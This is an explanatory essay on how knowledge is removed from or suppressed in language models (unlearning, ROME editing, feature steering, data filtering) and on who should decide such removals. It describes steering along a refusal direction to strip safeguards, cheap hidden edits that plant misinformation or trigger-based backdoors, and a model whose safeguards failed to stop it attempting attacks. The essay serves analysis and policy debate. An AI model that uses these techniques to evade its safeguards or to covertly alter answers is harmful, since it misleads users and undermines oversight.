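# Who should be allowed to remove knowledge from widely used AI models

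## What it means to remove knowledge from an AI model

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding assistants, customer service tools and a growing share of web search. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in daily life at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. They ask it about medicine, law, history and politics, so anyone who can decide what a widely used model leaves out has some influence over what many people learn.

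Developers have several ways to remove chosen knowledge from a model or keep the model from expressing it. These methods work on any subject, so one that works on the recipe for a nerve agent also works on facts about a massacre or jokes about a president. People disagree about who should be allowed to use them and under what conditions.

### How a model stores what it has learned

A model acquires its knowledge through training rather than from developers writing it in. Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model works out its own strategies during training, and that these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers." The model is a network of simple processing units in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, the developer feeds the network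 enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network makes a wrong prediction. After weeks or months, the weights store what the model has learned and determine its answers. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026).

A model's weights are far too few to hold a copy of its training text. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, but it trained on roughly 7 terabytes, about two thousand times as much. The model mostly retains patterns that many texts share, along with some passages that it can repeat word for word.

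A fact stored in this way has no single location in the model. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of the statement that Joe Biden is the US president, which appeared in news articles, books, casual messages and Liu's own blog post. Each of these texts changed the weights slightly. A layer also represents more concepts than it has units, an arrangement called superposition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this makes it practically impossible to match a particular unit with a particular concept.

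Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced single facts through two small models, each with about 8 billion weights. They gave a model the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which it should complete with "German". Then, at chosen layers, they replaced the internal signal for Merkel with the signal for Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer stayed "German", the model did not need those layers for that fact. Most facts required more than one layer, often with unneeded layers in between. Most also had at least one backup, a larger set of layers deeper in the network that could produce the same answer although the model does not normally rely on it. The pattern may differ in the largest models, but it suggests that disabling the layers a model normally uses for a fact may leave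 a backup that can still produce it.

Some of what a model can tell a user never appeared in any training text. Gray and Smith (2025) give an example in *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of an expert meeting for the Future of Privacy Forum. A model that learns from one sentence that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday, and from another that John's house is in Washington, can infer where Lucy will be. Neither sentence states that she will be in Washington, so deleting only the sentences that do would not remove this knowledge.

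### Removal and suppression

Removing knowledge from a model changes it so that it no longer holds that knowledge, whereas suppression keeps the model from expressing knowledge it still holds. The two are easy to confuse because in either case a user may see only that the model does not answer.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, defines removal strictly. Its standard example is deleting the unwanted items from the training data and training a new model from scratch. It classes most adjustments to a finished language model as suppression, because nothing guarantees that the knowledge has left the weights. Developers often use a looser definition, under which such an adjustment counts as removal if the knowledge is actually gone afterwards, which has to be established by testing.

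Even strictly removing material from a model's training data does not guarantee that the model won't produce it. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed Disney artwork. Bogen and colleagues show that it can still draw a passable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures included people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a model can produce a phone number that was not in its training data from what it has learned about phone numbers in general.

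### Where content can be withheld, and by whom

Who can remove knowledge from a model depends first on who holds its weights. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone can run, inspect and change it. With a closed model, only the developer holds the weights, and outsiders can only send in questions and get answers back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) says the answers come from "a hidden procedure", which may include more than one model and further processing before and after. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so both kinds matter. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that publication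 can't be undone.

There are five points at which someone can withhold content.

| Point | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves material out, so that the model never learns it (data filtering) | The developer, before training |
| Weights | Further training or adjustment makes the model behave as if it had never seen certain data (unlearning), or a small targeted change replaces one stored fact with another or with a refusal (knowledge editing) | The developer of a closed model; anyone with a copy of an open-weight one |
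| Internal activity | Software strengthens or weakens an internal direction that represents a concept while the model runs (feature steering) | Whoever runs the model and can reach its internals |
| Hidden instructions | A text that the user does not see tells the model what to avoid | The developer, and companies that build products on the model |
| Filters | Separate software stops a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user | Whoever operates the service |

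A government directly controls these points only if it builds its own model, but it can give orders to the parties in the right-hand column. A content mandate is a rule about what a model must or must not say.

Data filtering is the only one of the five methods that is applied before the model learns the knowledge. Moonshot AI used it in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking material from the training data before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. A developer who decides to filter something after training has finished must retrain the model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

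Feature steering changes a model's internal activity but not its weights, so the effect lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. Anthropic's researchers had Claude complete a rhyming couplet for which it had already selected the word "rabbit". When they subtracted the "rabbit" concept from its internal activity, the line ended in "habit". In another test, they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Swapping the internal concept of Texas for that of California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

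An even cheaper method is for a company to give the model a hidden instruction, such as to pretend it has never heard of Harry Potter. Liu observes that this works best for famous subjects, because a model must have learned a subject well to act as if it hadn't. To hide an obscure person's address, the instruction would have to include the address, which might then leak.

Filters are the crudest of the five methods and, at least until recently, the most common. The experts convened by Gray and Smith in July 2025 agreed that most developers relied on filters, and that neither retraining nor weight-based unlearning was in routine use. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error instead of printing certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom the chatbot had falsely described as a convict. According to TechSpot, OpenAI had responded to his complaint by hard-coding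 a filter on his name. Willison (2024), a software developer, pointed out that the block affected only OpenAI's consumer apps. Programmers using the same models through OpenAI's developer interface could still get the names.

### How this differs from taking down a page

A change to a model's weights affects every product that uses the changed model, whereas deleting a post from a platform removes one copy from one place. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, points out in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that the same model may underlie its maker's chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and an independent developer's writing app. The bank and the developer can add their own restrictions, but they may find it much harder to undo one that came with the model.

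Altering a model's weights affects everyone who uses those weights, in every country, whereas a company can switch a filter on in one country and off in another. Search engines can also limit removal by country. They use de-indexing, which removes a link from the results for certain queries while the page itself stays online. In a 2019 case, the EU's highest court required Google to de-index links on its versions for the member states but did not require it worldwide.

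Users may also not notice that knowledge is missing. A deleted page often leaves a dead link or a notice, but a model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still write fluently on the subject. Liu describes an attempt to make a model unlearn Harry Potter by training it on plausible substitutes, such as a Mr Potter who studies baking instead of magic. When Anthropic's researchers activated the internal features that signal a known name, Claude stated quite consistently that Michael Batkin, about whom it had no information, played chess. Users can see a refusal, but the reasons models give for it are unreliable. The Oversight Board found models that cited general policies against criticising named leaders and then criticised other named leaders on request. Censorship can also vary with the user's language. NIST, the US standards agency, found one Chinese model highly censored in Chinese and relatively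 uncensored in English.

Changes to a model are harder for outsiders to demonstrate than changes to a web page, which anyone with a saved copy can show. If a developer filtered the training data, an unfiltered version of that model may never have existed. If it edited the weights of a closed model, it may have kept the original weights, but outsiders have neither the original nor the edited ones. This complicates an audit, in which someone other than the developer examines a model to establish what was changed and with what effect. Open-weight models are easier to examine, provided the developer published the version from before the change. Otherwise, an outsider can compare a model's answers across topics, or compare it with other models. The Oversight Board did both and found that models criticised some governments markedly more readily than others, but it could not establish the cause.

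Removing knowledge from a model is in one respect milder than deleting it from an archive, because the books, articles and court files that contain it survive. A user can paste their text into the conversation, and many systems can search the web, so a model can still use information that has been removed from its weights.

### Four test requests

Arguments about removing knowledge from AI models tend to go wrong when one side is thinking of bioweapons and the other of censorship. Four requests to the developer of a widely used model illustrate both concerns.

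Hazardous knowledge is information that could materially help someone cause mass harm, such as a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous, or methods for cyberattacks or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. The pathogen protocol also draws on the same virology that vaccine researchers use, and even if it is deleted, a model may be able to piece together steps that no single document sets out.

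A developer might be asked to remove a model's knowledge of the killings of 1989, when Chinese troops fired on civilians in Beijing while crushing the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. The killings are public knowledge and thoroughly documented, and knowing about them gives nobody the means to cause mass harm. They are discussed in histories, memoirs, news reports and biographies of politicians, so it is not obvious how much the request covers. A narrower request might remove only knowledge of the deaths and keep knowledge of the protests.

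A request to delete satire of a religion concerns a kind of writing rather than a fact. A model trained without any examples of it could still produce it by combining what it has learned about the religion with what it has learned about satire in general. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted pictures removes too little, while removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue removes far too much. Somebody would also have to decide where satire ends and criticism or scholarship begins.

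Unlike the story about Brian Hood, some information that people might want removed from a model is true, such as a private person's old conviction. The model may have learned of it from a single newspaper article. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have personal data erased, but lawyers still dispute how that right applies to a trained model. A filter would have to keep a record of the information it hides, and it could also affect the wrong people. David Mayer was one of the names that made ChatGPT stop responding, and multiple people share that name, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

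### Five views on who may decide

One view is that developers should decide what their own models contain. Another is that governments should decide, through laws or orders to developers. A third is that the law should forbid anyone from secretly altering a model's answers. A fourth is that courts and privacy regulators should decide, as with search results. A fifth is that whoever decides must meet international human rights standards and disclose the decision. A further proposal would avoid much of the choice by leaving the knowledge in the model and restricting who can access it.

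## How editing, unlearning and steering work on any subject

Unlearning, knowledge editing and feature steering can all change a model's answers after training. Someone has to specify a target for each: a collection of texts for unlearning, a fact for editing, or a concept for steering. Each method then uses the same calculations whatever the target is.

### Unlearning

An unlearning request divides a model's training data into a forget set, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, define the ideal result as the model the developer would get by training again from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning algorithm is meant to turn the existing model into that one without the full retraining.

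Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Marino and colleagues therefore define unlearning in terms of probabilities. For any outcome, such as a model that completes a particular sentence with a particular name, the probability that unlearning produces it must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small allowance δ. The same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the unlearning is approximate, and any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

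Nobody can check this directly for a large model, because that would require the retraining the developer wanted to avoid. Researchers use small artificial tests instead. One of the most common, TOFU, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers briefly train a model on all of them and then make it unlearn some of the authors. They compare the probabilities it assigns to true and false answers with those of a model that never encountered those authors (*K-Bench*, 2026). In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) tried four standard unlearning methods on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, removing a tenth of the material. None of the resulting models was similar enough to the comparison model to pass, and two of the methods cut the model's score on everything else to zero.

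Researchers often have no clean list of the texts that taught a model about a real subject, so they assemble samples. For biology, WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, uses the PubMed papers behind its test questions as a forget set and PubMed papers on general biology as a retain set, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). The same method works for people. *RepSelect* (2026) used 801 passages about ten famous people as a forget set and 658 passages about ten others as a retain set. The names came from *RWKU* (2024), a benchmark that offers 200 celebrities as targets for removal. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes a single toolkit that lets researchers run the same 13 algorithms on invented authors, books and news articles, and hazardous knowledge.

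To remove a model's knowledge of the 1989 killings in Beijing, a developer could put accounts of them in the forget set and other texts on Chinese history in the retain set. Moving accounts of the protests from the forget set to the retain set would narrow the removal to the deaths. To remove satire of a religion, the developer might put satire of other subjects and devotional writing about the same religion in the retain set. The developer would have to choose these texts by hand, but would not need a new algorithm.

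Most of the algorithms reverse the ordinary training step, which adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. The loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, usually while continuing normal training on the retain set. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, give the combined step, which in simplified notation is:

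θ′ = θ − a∇L(retain) + b∇L(forget)

Here θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss on each set. The gradient, ∇L, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The developer chooses the step sizes a and b, and a larger b makes the model forget more of the target but does more damage to other knowledge.

The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can continue until the model produces nonsense. Negative preference optimization reduces this risk by comparing the model with its original version. Let r be a passage's current probability divided by its original probability. With the method's smoothing parameter set to 1, the push to lower the passage's probability is proportional to r/(1 + r). Once the passage has become ten times less likely, the push has fallen to about 18% of its initial strength. As a side effect, the method raises the probabilities of other words, because a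 model's probabilities for the next word must add up to one. Shankar and colleagues describe how probability can move to paraphrases, so that the model no longer produces the exact passage but still conveys its content.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes another method, representation misdirection, which trains the model to respond to text from the forget set with internal activity close to a random pattern. The model then has little meaningful information to use when a user raises the subject.

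Shankar and colleagues reviewed gradient-based methods published up to mid-2026 and found none that makes a large model equivalent to one retrained without the data it was meant to forget. This supports Bogen and colleagues in classing such methods as suppression. Experiments are needed to determine how long the suppression lasts. Marino and colleagues also note that if a model forgets an item too thoroughly, an observer may be able to infer that the item was in the training data. This could draw attention to an old conviction that someone wants forgotten.

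### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing can work from a single example. Its classic method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

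To find where to make the change, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual statements to complete. They then blurred the subject's name with random noise, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. When they restored the original internal activity at one place at a time, restoring it in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 of those points on average. This suggested that the middle layers play a large part in recalling facts about a subject, although later experiments by Hochman and colleagues indicate that backups exist elsewhere.

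ROME treats one matrix, or grid of weights, in a middle layer as a lookup table. The layer turns the subject's name into a list of numbers called a key. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives another list, the value, which encodes what the model has stored about the subject. To make an edit, Meng and colleagues first compute the key, averaging it over many short random openings so that the edit will work in different contexts. They then search for a value that leads the model to give the new object, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the subject is. The Space Needle should move to Paris but remain a tower. Finally, they change the matrix W so that the key k returns the new value v:

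W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the new value and the old one. C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and is included to limit the effect on other stored facts. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. "Rank-one" means that the whole change is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify edited layers.

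Suppose, for example, that W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the subject's key is (1, 0), and C is the identity matrix, which drops out of the calculation. Multiplying W by the key gives the old value, (2, 0). The editor wants (0, 3), so the value must change by (−2, 3). With this key, the formula adds that change to the first column of W and leaves the second column alone. The edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 1) and (3, 1).

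| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), an overlapping subject | (2.0, 0.8) | (0.8, 2.6) |

The unrelated subject keeps its value because its key doesn't overlap with the edited one. The subject with the overlapping key receives 0.6 of the change, or (−1.2, 1.8), because its key points partly in the same direction, although nobody asked to edit it. In a real model, similar landmarks or people with similar careers might have overlapping keys.

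An editor can protect the overlapping subject by choosing a different C. If C⁻¹k points along (0.8, −0.6), the edited matrix has the rows (0, 2.5) and (3, −1.25). The edited key still returns (0, 3) and the overlapping key still returns (2.0, 0.8), but the unrelated key's value moves from (1, 1) to (2.5, −1.25). With only two dimensions, an edit cannot preserve both of these values. Real layers have more room because they have thousands of dimensions. AlphaEdit, a newer method, uses that room by restricting changes to directions that leave a chosen body of knowledge intact, though someone still has to decide what that body includes.

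Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of deliberately false statements. After the edit, GPT-2 XL assigned the false object a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96% of cases when the statement was reworded. The edits did little damage to neighbouring subjects. The model favoured the correct answer on 75% of related facts, down from 78% before editing, compared with 40% after ordinary further training. The edits also had unspecified effects. When the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

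ROME changes one fact at a time and works in only one direction, so an edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark. It also does poorly at bulk removal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as a special case of editing, in which the new object is a refusal such as "I don't know". They used ROME to remove 40 facts from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. A score for how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones fell to 0.01 on those facts, but also to 0.04 on facts it should have kept. AlphaEdit did much better, with scores of 0.08 on the facts to be removed and 0.69 on those to be kept.

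The editor also chooses what replaces the old answer. Hossain and Kagal tried three replacements for facts about an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The model could answer with just the word "dummy", attribute a nonexistent cookbook to the author, or say that it had no information and mention *Pride and Prejudice* instead. With "dummy", ROME passed the test of forgetting that the four unlearning methods had failed, but the model's score on other material was 0.153, against 0.614 for the comparison model. ROME did even worse with the other replacements. The cookbook is arguably the worst replacement for users, because it alone gives them no sign that something is missing.

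Editing can be applied to more than facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's name with a phrase that describes an action.

### Feature steering

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers on feature steering and related techniques. They describe a procedure with two steps, which are to find how a model represents a concept and then to alter that representation while the model handles new inputs. In the simplest version, a researcher collects the model's activity on texts that express the concept and on texts that do not. The average difference between the two is a direction, v, and the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activity h:

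h′ = h + λv

In steering, a positive coefficient λ strengthens a concept and a negative one weakens it. Wehner and colleagues count behaviours, tasks, entities, pieces of knowledge and personality traits as concepts. An operator can switch steering on for one request and off for the next.

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, applied steering to censorship itself. They use the word for any restriction that keeps a model from giving users certain information, without judging whether the restriction is justified. By comparing a model's activity on requests that it tended to refuse with its activity on requests that it tended to answer, they found a direction that runs from compliance to refusal. Their formula has an additional term:

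h′ = h − proj(h) + λv*

The term proj(h) is the part of the activity that already lies along the direction, and v* is the direction scaled to the strength of a full refusal. Subtracting proj(h) brings every request to the same neutral point, so λ alone sets the level of censorship. If the direction is (1, 0), v* is (4, 0) and the activity is (3, 1), setting λ to 1, 0 and −1 gives (4, 1), (0, 1) and (−4, 1). The second number, which stands for everything else in the activity, stays the same.

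Cyberey and Evans tested this on eight small open-weight models. With λ at −1, the average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests fell from 66–97%, depending on the model, to 2–16%. With λ at 1, the probability of refusing harmless requests rose from 1–3% to 47–100%. A single direction could therefore remove a safeguard or make a model refuse almost everything. Because this direction controls refusal in general, someone who wanted to censor only one subject would need a narrower direction or would have to apply this one only to requests on that subject.

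Cyberey and Evans found another kind of censorship in small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. These models skipped the reasoning on 60% to 75% of questions that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable, but on only 2% to 5% of harmful requests. Many of the answers given without reasoning followed the government's position rather than refusing. They found a direction for this behaviour too. When they steered against it, one model explained why the events at Tiananmen Square are a taboo subject, so it already had at least some of the knowledge.

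Researchers have also used steering for unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports an attempt to suppress dangerous biological knowledge in a small Google model by setting chosen internal features to a strongly negative value. One feature responds to mentions of the coronavirus pandemic and related medical terms, and another to terms for viral infections and their effects on health. Those descriptions would fit public health information as well as weapons instructions. The researchers name censorship as a key ethical risk of unlearning and call for transparency about what developers remove.

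### Who sets the limits

None of these formulas includes a measure of how dangerous the knowledge is. Unlearning depends on the texts in the forget set, ROME's update depends on a key and a value, and steering depends on the examples used to find the direction. The same code will run if someone replaces papers on pathogens with memoirs of 1989. The subject can affect how well a method works, since a technical protocol may appear in a few hundred papers while a famous event appears in many kinds of writing. But poor results would not stop a developer who cared little about damage to other knowledge.

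Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, make a similar argument about data filtering, training on human preferences, hidden instructions and filters. A method that keeps a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also withhold historical facts or political opinions "in the same technical way". They do not want researchers to stop developing such methods, because models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists. They also consider the objection that a government that wants to censor has other tools and could simply ban a model. That is true, and China already keeps out Western models. But a ban is easy to notice, while people who use an altered model may not realise that anything is missing.

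Cyberey and Evans call their method "agnostic to the purpose of the censorship". They give the example of a company that steers a model to refuse more often for children and comply more often for business customers, much as search engines offer different safety settings. A dissident could use the same technique to get around political censorship, and a criminal could use it to write phishing messages.

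Limits on what is removed therefore have to come from whoever chooses the target, or from rules that bind them. If a company accepts deletion requests from the public, people outside the company partly make that choice, and Marino and colleagues warn that some may file fake requests.

### The risk of cheap, hidden edits

Some edits may come from people with no authority to make them. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, argue that editing is dangerous because it takes few resources and is hard to notice. People with limited programming skills can edit a model using free software libraries. Changing ten facts in a Llama model with 7 billion weights takes almost three minutes with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that handles many facts at once. A method that uses a separately trained helper network does it in less than seven seconds.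 The edited model runs as fast as before and usually behaves normally on other subjects. Users who notice a false answer are likely to assume it is an ordinary AI mistake.

Researchers have shown that editing can insert misinformation into a model, such as the claim that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19. Others needed 15 examples and two minutes to plant a hidden trigger that changes a model's answers whenever certain words appear. Youssef and colleagues add that platforms such as Hugging Face let anyone publish a modified model without checking the changes. Someone could upload a model that summarises news better but also contains a few political edits.

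One objection is that editing tends to break models. A single ROME edit sometimes makes a model's output collapse, and a long series of edits makes the model forget earlier edits and eventually become useless. Youssef and colleagues reply that other researchers have largely fixed these faults. Li and colleagues' results partly support this, since AlphaEdit preserved most of the knowledge that ROME destroyed. Even ROME would be enough for an attacker who wanted to change only one or two facts.

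Another objection is that most people use closed models, which outsiders cannot edit. Youssef and colleagues respond that open-weight models are often preferred by journalists and organisations with confidential data, whose writing can reach millions of readers. Employees with access to a closed model's weights could also tamper with it. Unedited models already contain bias and falsehoods, but Youssef and colleagues argue that tests for these often look for broad patterns, which a few targeted edits may not produce.

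Their proposed remedies include independent checks on how a published model was modified, and badges for publishers who declare their edits. They also suggest designing models that lose their general abilities if anyone edits them without a private key, which the developer could keep or share with trusted organisations. If such a key proved feasible, it would stop a stranger from quietly changing a model's answers about 1989, but the developer, or a government with power over the developer, could still make the same edit.

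## The view that developers should decide

On this view, the company that trains a model decides what to remove from it, and nobody else can order or forbid a removal. Supporters argue that developers are in the best position to choose. In the United States, they can also argue that the Constitution protects the choice as a form of speech.

### What developers know and can do

A developer holds the training data, the versions of the model saved during training and the results of internal tests. It can train a model with and without some material and compare the two, which is the most direct way to find out how removing that material affects the model. Outsiders rarely have the data or the money for this, so a regulator who had to approve each removal would depend largely on the developer's account.

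Developers can also act before anyone uses the model. A court that took up a complaint six months after an open model's release could do little about the copies people had already downloaded.

Liability gives developers a reason to be careful. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the victims may sue the company that made it. But the threat of lawsuits also pushes companies towards removing too much, because a hospital can show what it lost, while a student who never learns about a massacre usually doesn't know that anything is missing.

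Competition discourages developers from removing useful knowledge, because a model that can't answer virologists' questions loses them to a rival. If developers make different choices, knowledge removed from one model will often remain in another, whereas a government order could remove it from all of them. Competition protects customers best when they can tell what a model lacks and can switch to another.

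### Editorial judgment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what governments and courts can do to speakers. If choosing a model's contents counts as speech, a state cannot easily forbid a developer to remove something or order it to put something back. The argument starts from a newspaper case, *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). The Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in papers that had criticised them, because the law interfered with editors' decisions about what to print.

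*Zhang v. Baidu* (2014) applied this reasoning to a search engine, and its facts resemble the request to delete knowledge of the 1989 killings. Eight New York writers and producers who supported democracy in China sued Baidu, a Chinese search engine, alleging that it had worked with the Chinese government to keep their work out of the results it showed in the United States. Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal district court in Manhattan, took the allegations as true and still dismissed the case. He held that a search engine exercises editorial judgment when it selects and ranks results, so a court could not punish Baidu for disfavouring a political view. He also observed that anyone unhappy with Baidu could easily use Google or Bing.

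*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. Justice Elena Kagan nonetheless wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed under its own content rules, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. She left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave the tool to work out what that means.

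In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app that uses a language model to play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal district court in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

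None of these cases concerned the choice of training data, where a developer might have a better argument than Character Technologies did. No employee chose the chatbot's sentences, but when a company filters accounts of a massacre from its training data, people pick the subject and approve the result, which looks much more like editing.

However, the speech argument could weaken the argument from liability. Furman saw a strong case for shielding search results from most civil lawsuits. If courts gave models the same protection, developers would keep the power to decide but lose much of the legal risk that gives them a reason to decide carefully. The First Amendment also restrains only American authorities, so it would not help a Chinese developer resist an order from Beijing.

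### Moonshot and the hacking data

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of a developer removing knowledge from its own model. The company had noticed that the model became better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

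The developer had reason not to rely on teaching the model to refuse. When US and UK government testers examined the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, according to NIST.

To measure the effect of the filtering, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without it. The tasks were based on real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, explains that the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts, with no strict time limit, to write an attack that ran arbitrary code in an isolated environment and retrieved a hidden string.

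| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Antipov cautions that the score does not mean the model could break into eight out of ten programs, because the test supplied a hint and code already known to be vulnerable.

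Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. It also argued that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Maier adds that Moonshot placed the released model behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. According to Moonshot's figures, as reported by Constantin, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released version does not. Because this standard is relative to other models, it permits more hacking skill whenever a competitor releases a stronger one.

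Moonshot disclosed what subject it removed, which stages of training the removal affected and how much performance fell. It said little about the training data, so outsiders cannot tell which documents it treated as security material. It also used its own benchmark. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering probably left much of K3's existing knowledge in place.

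Most importantly, Moonshot published no evidence of how well the removal would withstand fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on hacking material. When Antipov wrote in late October, nobody outside the company knew how hard it would be to restore the skill. Moonshot has since put the weights on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports, so others can now try to restore it.

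Moonshot may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. AsiaOne mentions the proposal without linking it to Moonshot's decision, but as a Beijing developer, the company had an obvious reason to consider it.

### Filtering weapons data

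Anthropic has tried filtering weapons knowledge out of training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to score every document in a training set for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and dropped those that scored above a threshold. They then trained one model on the filtered data and another on the same number of unfiltered documents.

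On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. These models contained little knowledge of weapons even without filtering, so the experiment is a limited guide to how the same filter would affect a much more capable model.

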